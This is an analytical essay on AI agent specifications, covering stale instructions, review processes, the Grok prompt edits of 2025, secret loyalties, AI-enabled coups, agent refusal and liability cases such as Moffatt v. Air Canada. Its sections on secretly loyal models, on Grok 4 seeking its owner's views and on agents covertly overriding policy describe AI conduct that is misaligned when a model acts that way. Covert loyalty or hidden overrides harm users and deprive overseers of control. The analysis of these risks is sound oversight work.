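| "Offer no new loyalty vouchers. Honor old ones until June." | Rule for a transition | The sentence, including its exception |

Finance has the authority to set the refund window, so the window in its policy is a rule. The engineer who summarized that policy in the system prompt had no such authority, so the summary only describes what finance decided. If finance changes the window, the agent should follow the new policy rather than the summary, even though the summary is worded as a command and reaches the model with more authority than the policy does.

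An agent therefore can't always tell from the wording whether a statement is a rule or a description. "Use `print()` for progress messages" sounds like a rule, but the developer who wrote it may only have been describing what everyone did. Zarzycki used language models to sort the statements in instruction files. In an average repository, about 53% were rules, 30% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and links. When he labeled 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models on rule or description in only 82% to 83% of the cases he compared. Given that much disagreement, an agent will sometimes guess wrong too.

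Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark rules that are goals, and to state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, "Do not use this library" would become "Do not use this library in new code; we are replacing it, and the old screens still use it." An agent that finds the library in 74 places can then tell that the rule is still current.

It also helps to give a reason for each directive, which 74.0% of those in Zarzycki's census lack. Suppose the returns skill tells the agent to refuse opened kettles "because the supplier won't take them back". If the supplier later changes its terms, a clerk or an agent who knows the new terms can see that the reason no longer applies. Without the reason, the rule would still look sound. Rules do become outdated this way, and nobody can tell by watching what happens in practice, because everyone may still be refusing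 opened kettles.

The retailer could use these distinctions to write a narrower version of Xu and Wu's sentence. It would tell the agent to check statements about couriers, addresses and stock against current records, and to trust the records if they differ. The agent would still follow rules on what customers may receive and what it may ask them, even if old cases differ. It would report both kinds of conflict. Nobody has tested such an instruction on a refund agent, so the retailer should run it on past cases before using it, including some from the first week of a new compliance rule.

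### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date is the deadline for the owner of a sentence in the specification to confirm that it is still right. An expiry date is when the sentence stops applying unless somebody renews it. Both make someone responsible for catching an outdated sentence before a customer does. Xu and Wu note that Claude Code's documentation asks users to review their files periodically and remove outdated lines, but this depends on someone noticing which lines have become wrong.

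Periodic review is slow to catch outdated text. If the retailer checks each text every 90 days and a sentence is equally likely to go stale on any day, it stays wrong for 45 days on average. With 15 customers a day asking for refunds between day 31 and day 45, the agent would wrongly deny refunds to an average of 675 customers before the review because of the forgotten number in the system prompt. A program that compared the prompt with finance's policy every night would limit that to about 15.

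The history of code paths is another reason to run checks when something changes. Among the stale statements that Ghimire and Damian could date, the median time before the folder moved or disappeared was only 20 days. Developers made 75% of their fixes on the day the code changed, and only 8% took more than 30 days. If people don't fix a line along with the change, it tends to stay out of date, so the best time to ask whether the agent's instructions need updating is when finance approves a new policy or the warehouse signs with a new courier. Treude and Baltes point out that developers can already run a check like theirs automatically on every code change.

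A person needs to review the results of automatic checks. Only 42% of the missing paths that Ghimire and Damian's program reported in instruction files were real errors. The others included examples, placeholders and files that the software creates later. Automatic checks also can't determine whether a 45-day window still makes sense. Only finance can answer that question, and the review date is set for that purpose.

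Reading every instruction takes a long time, though. The median repository in Zarzycki's census had 818 words of instructions. An executive responsible for 200 texts of that length would need about 11 hours to read them once, at 250 words a minute, and longer to think about them. Most of that time would go to sentences that are still correct. It makes more sense to set early review dates for sentences that can cost customers money or break the law, and for those that agents use in nearly every case. For code, Mehtiyev and colleagues similarly suggest checking the test commands first.

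Expiry suits instructions that were temporary from the start, such as a notice about a postal strike or a workaround for one version of a model, because nobody has to remember to delete them. For lasting rules, automatic deletion is a serious fault. If counsel's rule about faulty goods expired while she was on vacation, the agent would start telling customers that they had no remedy. As in the earlier calculation, automatic deletion helps only if most of the sentences that reach their date are wrong. A lasting rule should stay in force after its review date, and the reminder should go to the owner's manager if the owner doesn't answer.

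An agent may also keep doing what a sentence described after the sentence is deleted. Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the steps for adding a component, and in 20 of the 80 runs without them, agents still looked in the old folder because the structure of the code suggested it. If the retailer lets its instruction about the old depot expire, the agent may find the old address in past orders and send customers there, so somebody has to put in the new address.

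### Getting a reported conflict to its owner

Agents are often the first to encounter a stale instruction, so their reports could be the easiest way to find one, but they don't report reliably by default. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code named the conflict in nearly every run, while Codex almost never did. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Sonnet mentioned the stale test command in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the broken function, and in none of 20 when the report was vague. Sonnet usually met the command while checking its fix in the runs with the specific report, and while reproducing the bug in the runs with the vague one, so it may report a problem more readily when the problem comes up near the end of the task. When explicitly asked to, both of Xu and Wu's agents always reported the conflicts they found.

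A coding agent's final reply goes to a developer, who may be able to correct the file, but a refund agent's final reply goes to a customer, who can't edit the system prompt. Telling her that the company has two refund windows would also start an argument. The refund agent therefore needs a separate place to send reports. A useful report would contain the two conflicting texts, their versions, the case that exposed the conflict, and what the agent did.

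One stale number could produce 15 such reports a day, or 450 a month. Software should group them by the sentence they concern, so that finance gets one report with a count of 450 instead of hundreds of separate ones that people learn to ignore. The count also helps finance decide what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of severity because a rare conflict can be the most expensive.

The agent should send its report to whoever can resolve the problem. The maintainer, who often makes nearly all the edits in public repositories, can correct an address or replace an outdated copy with the current text. If practice no longer matches a rule, the rule's owner has to decide which to change. For example, if the agent reports that supervisors regularly refund customers on day 50, after the refund window has closed, finance may extend the window or tell the supervisors to stop. A maintainer who updated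 the text to match what supervisors do would be making that decision for finance.

For the same reason, the agent should propose corrections and let others make them. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that an agent that works around a missing path should mention it and offer the one-line fix. Suggesting a new path is safe because anyone can check whether the folder exists. But if the refund agent could rewrite rules to fit what it sees, it would turn a few months of lenient decisions by supervisors into the refund policy, and it might rewrite counsel's new rule about bank cards within a week.

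Customers will keep writing in while the agent's report is pending. The agent can act on a corrected fact at once, for example by using the courier's current address. It should normally keep following a rule it suspects is outdated, because it can't tell whether the rule is outdated or just unpopular. If following the rule could do harm that the retailer can't easily undo, the agent should pass the case to a person, who can make an exception for that customer while the rule's owner decides whether to change it.

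## When the specification serves the wrong interest

Sending a conflict to the rule's owner works only if the owner wants the rule to achieve its purpose. She may care more about something else, such as her bonus, and she has the authority to approve wording that serves it.

### Capture and its four routes

Capture means bending a specification to serve one party's interest against the purposes it is supposed to serve. Suppose the retailer's refund policy opens by stating that its purpose is to give customers the refunds they have a right to, quickly and at a reasonable cost. Marketing wants to compensate customers for late parcels with vouchers, because vouchers bring people back to the shop. It gives this reason openly, finance and counsel debate it, and marketing wins. Marketing benefits, but this isn't capture, because the others knew what it wanted and the vouchers are consistent with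 the policy's purpose.

Suppose the finance director's bonus depends on keeping refunds under a target. She adds a sentence to the policy: "Offer a repair first, and mention refunds only if the customer asks twice." Customers who don't know their rights then miss out on refunds that the policy exists to give them. This is capture, even though she owns the policy and had the authority to edit it.

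Capture is hard to identify unless somebody wrote down the company's purpose beforehand, because otherwise each department can describe its own gain as the company's aim. A company can change its purpose openly, though. An owner who announces that a chatbot will reflect his own politics hasn't captured it, and people who dislike those politics can use another one.

An executive who overrides review can make a specification serve their own interests. According to WBUR (2025), Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns. Even if colleagues reviewed the edit, his public deadline left them little room to object.

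A department can make the specification serve its own interest by controlling the drafting. If a retailer judges its support team by how many conversations the AI agent closes, the team may write returns instructions that tell the agent to end the chat after one offer. Finance checks the number of days allowed for returns, counsel checks the exception for faulty goods, and neither considers when the chat ends. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this, since the better-informed drafter decides whatever the approver doesn't study.

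When a vendor writes the instructions, they can serve the vendor's interest without anyone at the company deciding that they should. For example, the firm supplying the retailer's chat software might charge for each conversation that ends without a clerk, and its template might tell the agent to try three more answers before passing a customer to one. If the retailer accepts the template in its first week, the staff may be calling it policy a year later.

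An outsider's text can also enter a file that the agent trusts, for example when a company copies a public skill or imports a file that somebody else maintains. The model gives that text the same authority as the rest of the file. A company can reduce this risk by treating every outside update like one of its own edits, with a reviewer responsible for it.

### Grok's instructions of July 2025

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI says Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". Those commitments are the standard for judging Grok's instructions.

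Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions. The new text told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the version from two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI made these changes itself and published them, whereas the edits earlier that year were unauthorized.

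Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks. In June, after Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Musk also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to train Grok on. The replies included the claim that secondhand smoke isn't real.

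The New York Times later measured the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had published over time. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT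 or Gemini.

This is good evidence that the instructions tilted Grok's answers, since the reporters compared different instructions on the same questions. It is weaker evidence of why xAI wrote them. Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Musk attributes Grok's disagreements with him to mainstream training data, and if that data is biased, telling Grok to discount the media could make it more neutral. The answers that moved left don't establish xAI's motive either, because they may show only that a few sentences are an imprecise way to control a model.

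Still, someone correcting for bias would start from evidence that the answers were wrong, but in both cases above the fix followed an answer that Musk disliked. The answer about fertility is the hardest to defend, because making a chatbot neutral doesn't require it to share its owner's view of the greatest threat to civilization. The same edits would have been routine if xAI had described Grok as a chatbot with Musk's opinions.

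### The old instructions behind the antisemitic posts

On July 8, two days after the published edits, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Willison at first guessed that the new lines about the media and political incorrectness had caused this. xAI instead blamed an update made late on July 7 to code upstream of the bot, saying in a statement quoted by Engadget that it had brought back "a set of deprecated instructions".

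xAI said it had found the responsible lines through experiments, including removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to repeat the hatred in the threads it joined. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of the House of Representatives that it was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. She said the underlying model had not changed and other services that used it were unaffected.

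The timing fits, since Grok began disowning its posts at about the time the old instructions were no longer in use. But Willison also relays an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking that a tweak to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually easy to push in that direction. Grok's replies to users blamed "Elon's recent tweaks", but this is weak evidence because a model has no access to the history of its instructions, and Grok may have been repeating what people on X were saying.

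If xAI is right, the posts came from stale instructions and not from capture, since nobody at the company wanted them. But that explanation doesn't cover what xAI did deliberately. It had at some point wanted an agent unafraid to offend the politically correct, had just published a similar permission, and soon returned to that policy. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims, now with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

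Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, showed that a model can favor its owner without being told to. When asked about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that nothing in its system prompt told it to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added a line to the prompt saying that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

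### What US legislators asked

Three groups of legislators wrote letters within two weeks of the posts. One bipartisan group asked Musk what xAI had changed when he announced on July 4 that Grok had improved, why the company made the change, and what result it intended. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer published the letter in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025).

Senators and House members from both parties focused on procedure in their letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked which safety tests xAI runs before an update, whether it had followed a different process for the May 14 and July 4 updates, and which checks it had added after promising some in May. They also asked whether anyone had seen warning signs before the releases and, if so, why xAI went ahead.

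A group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a $200 million contract for a government version of Grok. They asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the system and whether the department had audited it. The concern here was the vendor, because whoever can edit the vendor's instructions may also change what the customer's agent does.

Asking whether xAI followed its process would reveal an edit that somebody had slipped past review, but not whether the people who run the review were using it to serve their own interests. Asking about the intended outcome comes closer to revealing that, because the company has to give a reason that others can compare with its stated purpose.

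### Why change control passes a captured edit

Change control checks that the right people approved an edit and that the agent does what they wanted, so the finance director's sentence about repairs would pass every step.

| Step | What the retailer checks | Why the sentence passes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The edit has an owner and a reason | She is the owner, and "reduce waste" is a reason |
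| Review | Finance and counsel approve | She speaks for finance, and counsel finds no false statement |
| Tests on past cases | The answers match those finance wants | She supplies the answers |
| Limited release | Nothing unexpected happens | Refunds fall, as she expected |
| Record | The exact text is on file | It is |

The tests are the least obvious weakness. Finance rewrites their expected answers after an honest change of policy, and an owner who serves the wrong interest can use the same power to make a correct answer fail.

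Adding reviewers helps if they are free to object. If three people review the sentence and each has an independent 50% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all three depend on the director for their next promotion and each objects only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

### Secret loyalties

Grok's published edits were easy to criticize because people could read them. A more serious worry is an AI system that secretly works for someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone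 must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which would exclude Grok 4's searches if xAI's explanation is right.

The larger danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power, as Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought and two colleagues argue in a 2025 paper (discussed in an interview by Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). People who seize power have normally needed soldiers, officials and clerks to cooperate, and any of these could refuse. If AI systems do that work, whoever secretly controls the systems needs far fewer willing people.

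The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to ordinary companies. Suppose 2,000 retailers use one vendor's refund agent and each handles 10,000 requests a month. A hidden preference that moves 1% of decisions from cash to vouchers affects 200,000 customers a month. Each retailer sees only 100 affected cases among 10,000, which looks like normal variation.

A loyalty is easier to hide by training it into the model than by writing it into a system prompt, which anyone with access to the file can read. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train hidden loyalties into models with public weights, in forms that auditors miss if they can only question the model and read its answers. They think market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as directives in a published specification, but secret ones call for technical defenses.

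*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the threat seriously but gives reasons to think it is easier to defend against than a model that develops bad goals by itself:

- Defenders could run an attacker's procedure themselves and learn what traces it leaves, though the essay calls this a weak claim.
- A human has to tell an AI researcher to install the loyalty, so a company can monitor what its people write to such systems.
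- One person is unlikely to have corrupted every laboratory's model, so models from different companies can check each other.
- Catching one attempt can remove the attacker as well as the loyalty.
- The list of likely beneficiaries is short, perhaps 25 people of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 more if it includes technical insiders, and auditors can test for loyalty to each by name.

Several of these defenses work only if the person installing the loyalty doesn't control them. The essay treats company leaders and states as the greatest concern, and notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring. Cross-checking also fails if one company gets far ahead of the others, which the essay considers more likely than not. Another objection is that "loyalty" is too strong a word. One reader pointed out that applications built on language models lack the continuity of a human agent, and asked whether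 a loyalty comes from the training or the prompt. The distinction matters because a company can edit its own prompt but not a vendor's model.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the approver

Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could quote new lines within days and reporters could rerun old ones. But the published prompts didn't include the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, and nothing in them explained Grok's searches for Musk's views. Publication works best if it covers everything the agent reads and includes the reason for each edit. A retailer that won't show customers its prompt can still show it to all its staff, and the finance director may hesitate to write "mention refunds only if the customer asks twice" where every clerk will see it.

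Having one person draft the text and another approve it protects against a self-interested drafter if the approver has different interests and reads the whole text. It does little against the director herself. The retailer could require someone outside the director's line of command, such as the board's audit committee, to approve edits that benefit their author. This would be slow, so it makes sense only for a short list of subjects, including bonuses, named competitors and the owner's affairs.

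An outside auditor can apply the New York Times's method to the refund agent by running 500 past requests under the old and new text and counting who gains and who loses. To catch the director's sentence, the auditor has to base the expected answers on the policy's stated purpose instead of accepting the director's answers. Auditors need access to the agent, its current instructions and their revision history. Even then, the company usually chooses and pays the auditors, and they may miss a loyalty trained into the vendor's model.

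Employees may notice capture before any auditor does, but fewer of them are in a position to notice when agents do the work. Dozens of clerks would once have had to carry out the director's instruction, and some would have complained, but now perhaps four people read it. People who read transcripts, as well as those who edit prompts, should therefore be able to take objections to someone the director can't overrule. Safety staff at Meta objected to romantic chatbots, but according to the state's filing, the chief executive had made the decision they objected to.

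### Whether an agent should refuse a legitimate author

If few people read an instruction, the agent may be the only reader with a chance to refuse it. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude part of this role by saying it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should express disagreement by raising concerns or declining, without deception or sabotage. The reasoning reverses the argument about coups, since a conspirator who needs thousands of agents to cooperate will struggle if they refuse.

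A model that can refuse whoever wrote its specification must defer to something else, and every option has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* discusses several options.

| Who or what has the final word | Main risk |
|---|---|
| The AI company | A chief executive with the final say could stage a coup |
| The government | In a constitutional crisis, the AI has to decide who the government is |
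| The written specification | Companies and governments have reasons to put themselves above it |
| Morality, as the AI understands it | Its views may be strange, and it may hide them |
| A simulated jury of ordinary people | The company may pick the jury to get the results it wants |

Small differences in wording also matter. According to the essay, an AI told to listen to a company's employees is hard to use for a coup because there are many of them and they disagree, but that obstacle is missing if the AI is told to treat the chief executive as the final authority.

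An agent that judges the company deploying it can also be wrong. It has access to one conversation and a few files, which may not show that counsel approved an odd-looking rule for a good reason. A dishonest customer could invent a story about corrupt management to get a refund. Because the provider trains the agent's sense of what is legitimate, every refusal moves some authority from the deploying company to the provider. After the July posts, for example, xAI told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values", which xAI had trained.

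An agent's wrong refusals would also outnumber its correct ones if improper instructions are rare. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is improper, and an agent refuses 90% of the improper ones and 1% of the proper ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, it rightly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999, so only about one refusal in twelve is justified. A company that sees those figures will probably turn the refusals off.

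This favors giving agents a narrow power to refuse. The refund agent could refuse to tell a customer that she has no legal remedy when she has one, because the harm is clear and the agent can check the rule. It shouldn't decide whether a 30-day window is too short or whether the press is biased. It could follow the director's sentence on the order of offers, but answer honestly the first time a customer asks about a refund, and report the instruction to someone outside finance.

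Refusing is also much safer than acting. An agent that declines, says so and accepts being shut down leaves people in charge, which is compatible with Microsoft's draft rule that human control comes first. An agent that secretly pays refunds because it distrusts the finance director replaces the policy's purpose with its own interest, or its idea of the customer's. This gives the retailer a second captured specification, which is unwritten.

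## Who answers for what an agent does under a bad specification

If the refund agent wrongly turns a customer away, she may have a claim for her money, and the retailer has to find out what went wrong. Liability is the legal duty to compensate her, and it usually falls on the company however it divides the work. Responsibility inside the firm covers who should have prevented the mistake, who has to correct it and whether anyone deserves blame. A customer can win compensation without knowing how the company divides that work, as an airline passenger in Canada did in 2024.

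### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot told Moffatt that travelers who had already flown could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after the trip.

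Moffatt flew, applied for a refund within a week of booking, and spent the next three months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and noted the problem so the airline could update it. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a financial loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and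 that the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. The airline presumably regarded the page as the canonical version. Its employees may have used that to decide which text to correct, but a customer had no way of knowing it.

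Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. He made two addition errors of ten dollars each, so by his own figures the damages should have been 670.88.

The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada A.I. Chatbot Decision* compares the tribunal to an American small claims court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the reasoning as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

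Air Canada lost partly because it offered little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without filing them and gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. The decision therefore doesn't establish whether the wrong answer came from a language model, an old script or a badly written rule. The legal test was reasonable care, so a company with good records of its testing might argue that it had been careful even though its chatbot made a mistake. Air Canada offered no such evidence, and the case leaves that argument open.

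The firm that supplies an AI system can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said more than 100 employers had rejected him sued Workday, whose software screened their applicants. A federal court in California let the case proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. In May 2025 it let him pursue the age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

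### Duties to regulators and shareholders

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that deploy high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, evaluating workers or assessing creditworthiness. A deploying company must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, the company must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

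These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment to July 27, 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that scores clerks' chats with customers very likely would be. A company can also make a system high-risk by editing its specification. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system to a high-risk one, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's heavier duties. A personnel manager could do this with a few paragraphs of instructions without ever learning that the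 firm's legal position had changed.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, is applying its existing rules to AI and does not plan extra regulations. On November 24, 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage them in real time and under stress.

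The guidance also covers customers who send their own agents. Firms should work out how to recognize such an agent, what its owner has consented to and what it may do. Calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorization. These rules wouldn't normally apply to a refund for a kettle, but the retailer might need the FCA's permission if its agent started arranging installment loans for customers.

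Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, have a duty of oversight named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board allegedly had no regular process for hearing about food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers.

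Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not the customers it harmed. The standard is also very hard to meet. One bad refund rule would fall far short, since directors can be careless without acting in bad faith. The claim would be stronger against the board of a payments company whose agents moved most of its customers' money, if the directors had never arranged to receive a report on those agents.

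### Four faults in the refund agent

None of these rules determines who at the retailer should have prevented a particular mistake. That depends on what kind of mistake it was. Suppose the refund agent gives wrong answers for four different reasons:

- **Wrong rule:** finance's policy tells customers that a product which fails after the refund window carries no remedy, although the law gives them one.
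- **Stale rule:** finance has extended the window to 45 days, but the system prompt still has 30.
- **Unapproved edit:** a marketing employee uses a shared administrator password to change 45 days to 300 for a holiday campaign.
- **Misread rule:** the text gives customers 45 days from delivery, and the model counts from the date of the order.

The table lists what each party could have done.

| | Wrong rule | Stale rule | Unapproved edit | Misread rule |
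|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter (finance analyst) | Asked counsel | Listed every copy of the old number | Nothing | Added a worked example |
| Approver (finance director) | Refused to sign without counsel's consent | Asked for proof that day 41 now gets a refund | Little, unless software alerted her | Asked for test results near the deadline |
| Maintainer (engineer) | Noticed the clash with counsel's rule on faulty goods | Searched for the old number | Noticed a change that nobody had proposed | Tested dates close to the limit |
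| Deploying company | Made legal review compulsory | Compared the copies every night | Blocked unapproved text and banned shared passwords | Had ordinary software count the days |
| Provider | Trained the model to question false legal claims | Trained the model to report conflicting texts | Nothing, since the text came through a trusted channel | Measured and reduced such errors in general |

If the rule was wrong and the agent followed it, most of the fault lies with whoever approved a legal statement without a lawyer. The retailer needs a record of the wording each reviewer saw, because a list of signatures can mislead. If a company lawyer approved a draft with a sentence protecting buyers of faulty goods, and finance deleted that sentence the next day, the lawyer's name would still be on the document, but the edit history would show that she had approved a different version.

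Responsibility for the stale rule changes over time. Suppose finance extends the window on March 1 and the agent reports the conflict on March 3, but the maintainer doesn't open the report until March 20 and fixes the prompt the next day. At 15 wrong refusals a day, the mistake affects 300 customers, including 30 before the report and 255 while it sat unread. The retailer should focus less on who forgot to update a copy of the rule and more on why nobody opened the report for 17 days. Perhaps the maintainer ignored it, or perhaps no manager had given anyone the job of reading it.

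To settle that, the retailer needs dated versions of both texts, the time of the report and the name of whoever opened it. The file's history alone would point to the wrong person. The `blame` command in Git, a version control program, lists who last edited each line. Here it would list the engineer who wrote "30 days" when 30 was correct, and who may have since left the company.

Similarly, Air Canada may not have known that its chatbot was wrong when Moffatt booked, but it did know after its employee recorded the problem in February 2023. If the chatbot had misled another traveler that March, the airline would have had a much weaker excuse.

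A customer who relied on the promise of 300 days would have a good argument under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, because she couldn't have known that nobody had approved the edit. Inside the retailer, the marketing employee is plainly at fault. But several people knew the password, so the access log shows only which account was used. The managers who tolerated the shared password made the edit possible and hard to trace. xAI publicly blamed an employee for the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, though the company had let that employee release the change alone. The retailer can prove this kind of fault by comparing the live text with the list of approved versions, if it kept both.

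Responsibility for the misread rule is the hardest to assign. The retailer could first check whether the rule was clear by showing it to ten clerks along with the order record. If some of them count from the order date, as the agent did, the wording is at fault. If all ten count from delivery, the model made the mistake.

The next step is to rerun the same case many times with the same text, order record and model version. If the model miscounts in 3% of runs, a test of 200 cases near the deadline would have had a 99.8% chance of revealing the mistake, so the retailer should have known. If it miscounts in only 0.1% of runs, the same test would have had an 82% chance of missing the mistake, and it is harder to call anyone careless for not finding it.

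Even without foreseeing the error, the retailer could have prevented it by using ordinary software to count the days, since the task takes no judgment and such software does it reliably. The provider could have known how often its model makes mistakes with dates, but it never saw this rule or this customer. It would carry more of the blame if it had changed the model without notice or advertised an accuracy that its own tests contradicted.

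### Records for reconstructing a decision

To find out why the agent refused, the retailer needs records from the time of the decision. If an investigator asks the agent afterwards, it will give a fluent answer, but it may have no reliable access to what caused the refusal.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for the full chain of records from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action, its effects and any feedback. The chain includes an entry each time one agent hands work to another. They distinguish the model's output from the agent's decision and from the action. This distinction matters if, for example, a refund agent's model writes "your refund is on its way" but a software check blocks the payment. Someone who read only the transcript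 could conclude that the customer got her money, while someone who read only the payment log could conclude that the agent had refused her.

For the four faults above, the retailer would need:

- the conversation, as the customer saw it
- the version in force, including every document the agent retrieved
- order records and other tool output, exactly as the agent received them
- the model version and its settings
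- the actions the agent attempted, and which ones software allowed or blocked
- who proposed, reviewed and released each text, and which wording they saw
- earlier complaints and reports about the same sentence, with the dates when someone opened them

The last two items are about people, so a company that logs only its software won't have them. An engineer can use the first five to establish that the agent used the old number, but not whether anyone had been warned.

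A company can also lose its case because it lacks records. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, although it was in the best position to know. Rivers therefore assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and he accepted the figure of about $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. Moffatt's screenshot proved what the chatbot had written. If the retailer keeps no transcripts, it will likewise have to rely on whatever its customers saved.

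Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for such disputes. Moffatt's chat took place 15 months before the decision, so a log deleted after six months would have been gone for the last nine. But keeping every conversation for years means storing a lot of customers' personal information. A sensible compromise is to delete routine conversations on schedule but preserve the whole record as soon as a customer complains. That rule would have saved Moffatt's log, because he sent the airline the screenshot within three months.

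### Is one named owner enough?

If several people each control part of a result, each can truthfully point to someone else. In the case of the stale rule, finance did change its policy, the maintainer never received a request to update the prompt, and the engineer's line was correct when he wrote it. GitLab and the World Economic Forum both want a named owner for this reason. The owner has to find out what happened and get it corrected, even if a colleague was involved. Knowing this in advance gives her a reason to ask about forgotten copies before customers find them.

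The objection is that the finance director may have had little control over the result. She owns the refund policy, but the maintainer may have the real authority over its wording. She clearly controlled the wrong rule, one of the four faults, and could have helped prevent the stale one. She could do little about a colleague with a stolen or shared password, or about a model that counts from the wrong date. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

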